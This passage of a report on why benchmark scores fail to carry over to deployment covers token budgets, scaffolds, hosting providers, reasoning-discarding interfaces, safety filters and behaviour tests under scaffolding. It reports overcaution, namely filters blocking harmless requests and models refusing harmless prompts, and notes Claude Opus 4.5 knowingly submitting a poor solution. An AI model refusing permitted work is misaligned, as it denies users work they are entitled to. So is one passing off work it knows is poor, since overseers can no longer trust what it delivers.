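| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 63 | $2.34 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum | 62 | $3.14 |

The last point costs $1.04 more per task, an increase of 38%. A customer who reads only the headline score of 66 and runs the model at low effort should expect 58, eight points lower entirely because of the budget. The whole curve would show the customer this in advance and help them decide whether the extra points are worth the money, which they often won't be. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Claude Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32.

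For tasks that either succeed or fail, Irregular proposes a single figure:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

This cost is high when the token limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this U-shape on their difficult tasks. The limit that minimizes this cost is sensible for a deployer that can try again after a failure, but it is too low for finding out the most a model can do.

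The formula leaves out the cost of checking, which can change which setting is cheaper. Suppose a low setting costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, while a high setting costs $6 and succeeds 50% of the time. With a free automatic checker, retrying at the low setting is cheaper, at $2 / 0.3 = $6.67 per success compared with $6 / 0.5 = $12 at the high setting. If a person must spend $20 worth of time checking each attempt, the high setting is cheaper, at $26 / 0.5 = $52 per success compared with $22 / 0.3 = $73 at the low setting.

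## Scaffolds, tools and prompts

A deployer that matches the token budget used for a reported score may still run the model in a different scaffold. A model only produces text, so the scaffold has to carry out any actions that text specifies, and two scaffolds can get very different results from the same weights.

### One run of an agent

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold first sends the model its instructions, a description of each tool and the bug report. The model returns some reasoning and a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The scaffold extracts the call, runs it in an isolated copy of the project and adds the output to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next action. This continues until the model indicates that it has finished or the run reaches a limit. The benchmark's tests then check the changed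 program.

Scaffolds can differ at every point in this loop. One may offer only a command line, while another adds web search and a file editor. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the scaffold must delete old material, summarise it or stop. When the model makes a mistake in a tool request, some scaffolds return an error message and let it try again, while others end the run and record a failure.

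Scaffolds also differ in how they plan. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, compares four of them in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the best. OpenAI's Codex is close to ReAct but has a better file editor. Anthropic's Claude Code can start extra agents to plan or search the code. Codex and Claude Code also have much longer prompts, with instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

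Prompt instructions can affect when a run stops. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

### One model in three scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same questions from GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. It used the 53 questions of GAIA's easiest level and the 86 of the next, with three attempts per question for each combination of model and scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

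The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, a planner wrote the next steps, an actor carried them out, and a rater either accepted the answer or sent it back. In the third, a planner wrote one plan at the start and an executor followed it. The table gives the level 2 scores, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
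| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On level 1 this held among the Claude models, where the gap between scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On level 2, Opus was the most sensitive of the three, although it was the strongest. Its gap of 28 points was the largest for any model, compared with 26 for Haiku and 22 for Sonnet.

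The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points do not measure the value of planning alone. Only the last two columns compare scaffolds with the same tools. In those columns, Opus's scores differ by about 1 point, but Haiku did 26 points better with a rater, and Gemini did 11 points better without one. The structure of the loop can therefore matter a lot by itself, but a deployer can't assume that a structure that helps one model will help another.

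The defect also makes the 28-point gap uncertain. Partway through the study, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that its software library could not read. This spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap for Opus to 14 points. The error arose after the scaffold had removed earlier web addresses from the conversation, which is more likely in long runs, so the spoiled runs were probably on harder questions than average. If so, leaving them out inflates the planning scaffolds' scores, and the real gap is between 14 and 28 points.

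To save money, Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off, although the original plan was to leave it on. A model that plans in its own reasoning may gain less from a separate planner, so the gaps could be smaller for a customer who uses the normal settings.

In smaller experiments, noise can easily look like a scaffold effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports differences of up to 4 tasks out of 15 between scaffolds for the same model. But rerunning one model in one scaffold, with nothing changed, shifted its result by 2 tasks.

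### Why prompts matter less on simple questions

Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. But the prompt and temperature made no significant difference in Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond runs.

A GPQA question takes one reply, but a coding task can take dozens of actions, so small differences in the success rate per action compound. If a task needs 20 correct actions in a row and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole run succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If a confusing tool description lowers the rate per action to 97%, the run succeeds only 54% of the time. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, which reduces the effect, but how easily they recover also depends on the scaffold.

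### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

A deployer choosing between models might not mind if all the scores fall together and the ranking holds. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used data from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to predict agents' scores on a full benchmark from their results on some of its tasks. For scaffolds left out of the fitting, the best predictions still put about 90% of pairs in the right order, which is encouraging at first sight. The predicted scores were less accurate, explaining 65% of the variation between agents, down from 90% when he left out only one agent at a time.

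However, each agent in this study is a model together with its scaffold. Ndzomga shows that a subset of tasks can rank these complete systems cheaply, but does not test whether a model that beats another in one scaffold also does so in a different one.

*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. It uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that runs many models in standard scaffolds. On GAIA, only about 58% of pairs of models kept their order, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the order mostly stayed the same.

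Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain how both results can be true. They split the differences between results into parts, including the model's general ability, the scaffold's general quality and the fit between that model and that scaffold. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change the ranking, but differences in fit do. If σ²_M is the variance of general ability and σ²_F the variance of fit, then with unlimited tasks and n scaffolds,

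reliability of the model ranking = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_F/n).

A reliability of 1 means differences in measured scores are due entirely to general ability. If ability and fit vary equally, testing in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 and testing in four gives 0.8.

Across nine HAL benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. These estimates are rough because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, but they suggest that buyers should compare models in the scaffold they intend to use, and that a longer benchmark won't make up for testing in the wrong one.

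Gundlach and colleagues also found that, in the strongest cases, a scaffold designed for a benchmark matched the accuracy of HAL's general-purpose scaffold at about a hundredth of the cost. After they allowed for cost and benchmark, differences between scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than differences between models. Both findings depend on the baseline, since almost any scaffold looks good next to a poor one. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely, as can happen when developers tune on the test. If so, a deployer with other tasks would gain less from them.

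### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Its hard version has 45 tasks. In late 2025, the HAL team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model had done far better when he tried it in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that when the team checked, switching the scaffold to Claude Code raised the score to 78%.

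Carlini had also found errors in the grading. To set the range of acceptable answers, the team had run each task by hand three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval. Where the three runs gave identical results, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Some other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team marked eight more answers correct and removed a task whose data was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

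The scaffold accounted for 36 points of the increase and the grading for 17. The team had not noticed the grading errors earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and many of the errors affected only agents good enough to find a correct answer in an unexpected way.

Other Claude models responded differently to the same change of scaffold.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
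|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 scored highest of the four models in CORE-Agent but lowest in Claude Code. With only 45 tasks, its drop could be due to chance, but Opus 4.5's 36-point rise is far too large to be. The HAL team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

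METR also tested Opus 4.5 and found no such jump. It measured the model's time horizon on METR's own tasks in Claude Code and in ReAct. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the results. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of resamples. METR also quadrupled the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, in case the model had run short of tokens, but this barely changed its time horizon.

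METR's result fits the HAL team's second explanation better than the first. If Opus 4.5 depended on Claude Code, it should have done worse in ReAct. A plain loop with few instructions may be nearly as good as a polished product, while a scaffold written for older models can be much worse than either. But METR used different tasks, and it notes that its adapted versions of the two commercial agents were still rough.

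### What a deployer can copy

A deployer has the best chance of reproducing a score when the scaffold is public. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its researchers checked their set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4 in the command-line version of Codex, whose code OpenAI publishes. A deployer can do the same and then replace one part of the set-up at a time with its own. It needs to start with the same version of the set-up, though. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says that an upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly, and its default graph now leaves out the older results.

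If the scaffold is a commercial product, such as Claude Code, a deployer can buy it and try to reproduce the score without knowing exactly how it works. This suits a company that wants a coding assistant. A company building its own product around the model may have to write a different scaffold, and the reported score is then a less reliable guide to the results it will get. The HAL team thinks that AI developers have a lasting advantage because they can train a model to work with their own scaffold, which outside companies usually can't do.

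A score is hardest to reproduce when the developer used an internal scaffold and has not described it. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the 62.4% that another research project, OpenSWE, had published for its model on SWE-bench Verified. OpenSWE had not released its scaffold, but its researchers privately shared a configuration. The attempt used the same temperature, context length and step limit, and scored 44.0%. It covered only 100 of the 500 tasks, so part of the 18-point gap may be because those tasks were harder than the full set.

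### Reconstructing the tools of gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released two open models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the smaller one at 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified at high effort. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 72.1% at medium effort without tools and 90.4% with them. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, points out that OpenAI disclosed neither the scaffold nor most of the tools. On SWE-bench's public leaderboard, which uses an open-source scaffold, the larger model scored 26%, compared with the 62.4% OpenAI published.

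Mavrin found in the logs of the leaderboard runs that the model had tried 860 times to use apply_patch, a file-editing tool that the scaffold did not have. He suspected that this was a habit from training, although it looked like a hallucination, and he searched for other such habits.

1. He took 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, gave them to the model without defining any tools, and recorded which tools it tried to use.
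2. He sampled more replies to learn what information each tool expected, such as a file path or a search term.
3. He asked the model to list its tools. It named more than 170, most of them inventions, so he compared the list with the tools that it had actually tried to use.
4. He defined the tools that passed this check and tested whether the model used them.

He recovered a command-line tool and four others that list, search, open and edit a project's files. Once he had defined the listing tool, the model used it in 99% of replies to prompts about exploring a project, up from 29%. The model used the tools reliably only when he put their definitions in the system message, the first block of instructions, rather than where OpenAI's guide says to put them.

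The other obstacle was the format of the messages. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own format, Harmony, but most software converts messages to an older standard called Chat Completions. Mavrin wrote a scaffold that keeps the original format throughout. Other models' scores can also depend on the message format. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the standard one.

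| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% |

This is strong evidence that the published scores were real and that outsiders had been using the wrong set-up. It doesn't prove that Mavrin's tools are identical to OpenAI's, and he did not measure the effects of the tools and the format separately. At high effort, he restarted runs that had exceeded the model's text limit until they produced an answer, and OpenAI may have handled such runs differently. He plausibly attributes the larger model's 36-point gap to the scaffold as well, but he reran only the smaller model.

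Deployers would struggle to recover the missing points, because doing so took weeks or months of investigation, or luck in finding the right logs.

### Whether better models make scaffolds matter less

Some evidence suggests that scaffolds matter less as models improve. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best available agents on SWE-bench with the best models in a simple ReAct scaffold. The advantage of the better scaffolds peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and AISI's later tests show signs that the gap is narrowing. Epoch AI also says that scaffolds make the most difference to weaker models.

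AISI is cautious about the trend, because the benchmark may have become too easy or scaffold builders may not have caught up with the newest models. Training data is another possible cause, since a model that has memorized a fix needs less help to find it. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommends against using one version of the benchmark because it is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems or solutions in training.

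Gaps measured in percentage points also shrink automatically as scores approach 100%. Suppose a better scaffold triples the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. A model that succeeds half the time improves to 75%, a gain of 25 points. A model that succeeds 90% of the time improves to 96.4%, a gain of only 6.4 points, even though the scaffold cuts its failures by nearly two-thirds.

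On harder tasks, the results from Starace and CORE-Bench go against the trend, since the stronger Claude models gained at least as much from a change of scaffold as the weaker ones did. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, partly because developers can improve a model and its scaffold together.

The most likely reading is that better models need less guidance but still depend on the right tools and a familiar message format. A stronger model can make its own plan, so elaborate planning scaffolds may well become less useful. It still can't search the web if the scaffold has no search tool, and instructions written for earlier models may worsen its performance. These studies used models from before the summer of 2026, so it remains uncertain how much today's best models gain from a better scaffold.

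## The model that deployers are actually served

A deployer that copies the budget and the scaffold behind a reported score still depends on whoever runs the model. That may be the developer, a cloud company or a smaller firm that hosts open models. The deployer sends text to a server and gets text back, and usually can't inspect what happens in between.

Every request includes a model name, and the server's settings determine which weights that name refers to. Some names refer to one fixed version, but others refer to the newest version, so the developer can replace the weights without the customer changing any code.

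The server may also hold a less precise copy of the weights. Developers often release weights as 16-bit numbers, and a provider can round them to 8 or 4 bits, called quantization, so that the model fits on fewer chips and runs faster. If the weights in one part of a model lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 evenly spaced values, and rounding shifts a weight by at most 0.004. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, and the shift can reach 0.067. Practical methods reduce the error by using a separate scale for each small group of weights, but some error remains, and it has more chances to change the answer in a long chain of reasoning.

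Providers also limit the length of a reply. A model that needs 40,000 tokens to work through a question will fail it if the provider cuts the reply off at 32,000. If a request doesn't specify an effort level, the server applies a default. This default may be lower than the level used in the published test, and the provider can change it. A safety filter can block a request or pass it to a weaker model.

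### Llama 4 Maverick and o3

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on Chatbot Arena. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version people could download ranked about 32nd when Arena tested it. Meta had tested 27 private variants, so luck may have added 13 to 22 points to the best one's score, but that is probably too little to explain a fall of 30 places, so most of the drop must have come from the change of model.

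On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, the released model scored within three points of Meta's figure when Epoch AI tested it. Someone who downloaded Maverick could therefore obtain one of its advertised results but not the other.

OpenAI's o3 is a more complicated case because the model and the computing budget both changed. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The model sees a few examples of how a rule changes a coloured grid and must apply the rule to a new grid. The non-profit ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished tasks in December 2024. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*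 (2025).

| Step | Score before and after | Loss | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview with 1,024 samples to preview with 6 | 87.5% to 75.7% | 11.8 points | Compute only |
| Preview with 6 samples to released o3, medium effort | 75.7% to 53% | 22.7 points | Model, training data and compute |

About a third of the 34.5-point fall is therefore due to the number of samples. The rest is harder to attribute to specific causes. The released model answered only 93 of the 100 tasks at medium effort, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, which accounts for at most 7 points. The preview gained about 1.6 points each time the number of samples doubled, so going from six samples to one might lower the score by another 4 points, or somewhat more if the first few samples are the most useful.

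That leaves roughly 12 points. Compute may still explain some of them, since the preview used about 56,000 tokens per sample and the released model may have used fewer. But OpenAI also confirmed that the two were different models. It had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training tasks. It did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI, and had tuned it for chat and other products. ARC Prize had not tested a preview without the ARC training when it published the December results, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many points that training added.

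High effort did not close the gap. At that setting, the released o3 returned only 37 of the 100 answers, with 82% accuracy. That figure is probably too high for the full set, since the tasks that came back first tended to be easier. If the missing answers count as failures, the score is about 30%, which is lower than at low effort. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because too few answers came back. A customer whose own system gives up after a time limit would also have to choose between excluding unanswered tasks, which probably inflates the score, and counting them as failures, which makes it very low.

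The first two ARC-AGI versions are now close to solved. The Decoder called them effectively saturated in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 had scored less than 3%.

### One open model from many providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model and sell access under the same name if the licence allows it. Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider matters by running gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and two other open models on GPQA-Diamond. It changed only the provider and averaged four runs for each combination of model and provider. Scores differed between providers for every model, and the gap was larger for some models than for others.

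Differences between providers' scores can be due to chance. At a score of 75%, four runs of 198 questions leave a standard error of up to 1.5 points from the randomness of the answers, so two equally good providers could differ by 4 points. But Epoch AI also found specific faults.

Several providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, especially requests for GLM-4.6 sent through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers. If a model would have answered 80% of questions correctly and 10% of requests fail, this rule lowers its score by 8 points. A company would get those points back if it could wait an hour and try again, which a live customer service can't do.

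Other providers returned empty or cut-off answers, in some cases because their real output limit was lower than advertised. Some GPQA-Diamond questions take gpt-oss-120b more than 32,000 tokens to answer, and Epoch AI dropped the providers that didn't allow that many. Its comparison for that model therefore leaves out some of the worst service a customer could have bought.

On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss-120b scored the same at low, medium and high effort because the correct setting did not get through from OpenRouter. Customers can spot this kind of fault only by comparing results at different settings, because an answer written at the wrong effort level looks normal, while a rejected request produces an error message and a cut-off answer looks incomplete. Customers who went to Amazon directly may not have had the problem.

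Epoch AI calls the provider the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, although elsewhere in the same article it says that the scaffold has the biggest effect on performance. Both can be true if the scaffold matters most for agents and the provider matters most for open-weight models answering simple sets of questions. Providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than the more established Qwen3. Providers tend to fix serving bugs over time, so the faults Epoch AI found in how these 2025 models were served may be gone, but a deployer that tests a new open model in its first week may be measuring the provider's early bugs.

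The developer's own API is a natural reference point for checking other vendors' versions of a model. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has published a tool that compares other vendors' tool calls with those from its own service. Detecting a less precise copy of the weights is harder. Epoch AI notes that the available methods require a correctly configured local copy, knowledge of the provider's software and access to settings such as the random seed, which some providers don't offer.

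### Interfaces that discard the model's reasoning

The interface a customer's program uses to reach the model can also change the score. With OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, the program resends the visible conversation at every turn, without the model's private reasoning. The newer Responses interface lets the program send the previous reply's identifier, and the server then restores the reasoning that led to that reply.

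This made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. The official test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each setting.

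OpenAI stood to benefit from a better score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect on unpublished games when it tested the next model in September. ARC Prize compares two set-ups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
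|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 | 59.8 points |

Reducing the effort from maximum to medium lowers the score by 24 points in the standard set-up but barely changes it with the adapter. Without its earlier reasoning, the model has to work out the game again at each turn, so more effort per turn helps a great deal. A deployer that measures the effect of effort before fixing its connection would conclude that it needs maximum effort, although medium effort with the adapter would score nearly as well.

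OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. A customer that uses the Responses interface with the same settings has a fair chance of getting a similar score, but one whose software discards the reasoning should expect 62.7% or less. Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%, also with an adapter.

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, rules out software built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any API customer can use, according to The Decoder. He accepts that companies may then use different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible for deployers because they can try to reproduce a score that depends only on public settings.

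The 23-point difference that MiniMax reports on tau-bench between its own interface and Chat Completions may have the same cause, since tau-bench also involves many turns. The effect is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% from using the Responses interface. A coding agent can reopen the files it has changed, which probably makes up for much of the lost reasoning. In an unfamiliar game, the lost reasoning may be the only record of what the model has worked out about the rules.

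### Changes under the same name

A deployer that reproduces a score one month may fail to do so the next. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had worsened Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations, and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Customers had complained well before the company found the causes, which were hard to identify partly because the faults came and went and affected people differently.

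Deliberate changes can also alter results. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that caught some harmless requests. Anthropic says a later update to the biology safeguards substantially reduced these false alarms. A biology company that tested Fable 5 before and after the update could have obtained quite different scores from the same weights. The older score would be of no use to the company, but the company might not know it was out of date.

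According to Anthropic's list of announcements, customers lost access to Fable 5 for a time and later regained it. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, says that government directives had forced earlier Fable and Mythos models offline. During the suspension, a company that had built a product on Fable 5 needed a second model and could obtain only that model's score.

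### Models for selected users

Claude Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Organisations apply for it through either a cybersecurity programme or a life sciences programme. Anthropic's November table gives scores for both versions on only one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | Not in the table | 76.3% |
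| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws) | Not in the table | 89.6% |
| De novo binder design (designing proteins) | Not in the table | 85.1% |

The 0.7-point difference on Terminal-Bench-Science is much smaller than the standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points that Anthropic gave for that benchmark in September, so the safeguards seem to have little effect on that score. The other three rows of the table don't show what performance a Fable customer would get. They don't show this for Opus 5.5 customers either, because Anthropic marks that model's three scores as measured "without safeguards". A buyer may mistake these scores for the performance of the product they would receive.

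In most of Anthropic's applications, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the cybersecurity filter flags, and Opus 5 answers those flagged for biology. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. Let f be the share of tasks that the filter flags, a the success rate that the unfiltered model would have on those tasks, and b the success rate of the fallback model. Then

points lost to the filter = f × (a − b),

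with b = 0 for a customer that has no fallback. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June, the filters flagged about 8% of tasks. If the unfiltered model would solve 75% of those and the fallback 55%, the loss is 1.6 points with the fallback and 6 points without it. On a security benchmark where the filter flags 90% of tasks, the same success rates give losses of 18 and 67.5 points. The rates of 75% and 55% are invented, but the example shows why a small loss on a general index is no guide to the loss in a restricted field.

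The formula assumes that the filter acts on whole tasks. But an agent may send a hundred requests in one run, and a single flagged request can cause the weaker model to do part of the work. If each request independently has a 1% chance of triggering the filter, about 63% of such runs will include at least one flagged request. A bank that uses the model to check the bank's software for weaknesses could therefore lose more performance than the number of flagged requests suggests.

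OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on launch day and said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it over the following days. Most deployers therefore had to wait only briefly for the model with the reported score. The 61% on CyScenarioBench that Anthropic's table lists for OpenAI is the score of a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, not Astra. The table also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon but gives no score for it on any of the three restricted benchmarks.

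Anthropic says the restrictions are meant to prevent misuse. It considers Fable 5.2 capable enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that someone could use it to carry out large cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The same skills are useful for defence, so the first restricted releases went to people who protect computer systems. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of these defenders and to infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a collaboration with the US government.

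Restrictions can also be temporary. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. A restricted model's score may thus be an early sign of what ordinary customers will soon get in most fields, though not in those the filters cover.

This disadvantages legitimate users in those fields. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask how to exploit the same flaw, and a filter that checks only the request can't reliably tell them apart. Anthropic's verification programmes address this by verifying the customer instead. They also cover Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so an approved security team can get fuller access to cheaper models. Until it is approved, a team paying for Fable 5.2 should still plan around Opus 4.8's results for much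 of its security work.

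## Safety results under deployment conditions

Some safety tests measure how a model behaves, such as how often it flatters users, gives biased answers or refuses requests. Others measure whether it has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into a company's network.

For behaviour, the harmful error is a positive shortfall. If a developer reports that a model resists flattering users in 90% of conversations and a deployer gets 80%, the deployer's customers get worse answers than it planned for. For a dangerous capability, the harmful error is a negative shortfall, which occurs when a criminal with a better scaffold gets more out of the model than the developer reported. The opposite errors can lead a company to reject a model that would have behaved well, or a developer to block legitimate security work, but those mistakes are usually easier to reverse than a harmful release.

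### Behaviour inside a scaffold

Most behavioural benchmarks give the model a question directly, while many deployers run the model inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared these two setups on four benchmarks, using 60,112 scored answers from six models available in February 2026. BBQ contains questions about short passages that invite stereotyped answers, and often the right answer is that the passage doesn't say. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The third benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones.

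Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the prompt. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls, and combined the results in a final call.

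ReAct and the critic each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one extra failure in every 14 answers.

| Benchmark | Safe answers when asked directly | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| BBQ | 90.8% | About −8 points |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.4 points |
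| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | +8.4 points |
| All four, pooled | 75.9% | −7.3 points |

The pooled figure gives more weight to benchmarks with more questions. TruthfulQA and BBQ have about 800 each and the other two have 500. If all four counted equally, the loss would be about 4.7 points.

Some of the improvements also came with worse results elsewhere. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer dangerous ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%). The critic made models slightly more accurate when a BBQ passage didn't contain the answer, but when the passage did contain it, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A company that adds a critic to reduce bias may get a product that answers "can't tell" too often.

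### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the workers rarely received the choices. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found answer options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five of the inputs at any worker position. A worker might therefore have to answer a question about a BBQ passage without being given the option "can't be determined". The final call received the full question again, but it also received the workers' answers.

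To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options to every worker and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

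Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The new worker prompt also told the models to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery. When Gringras asked models to reason step by step in a single call, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, so longer reasoning did not cause the loss.

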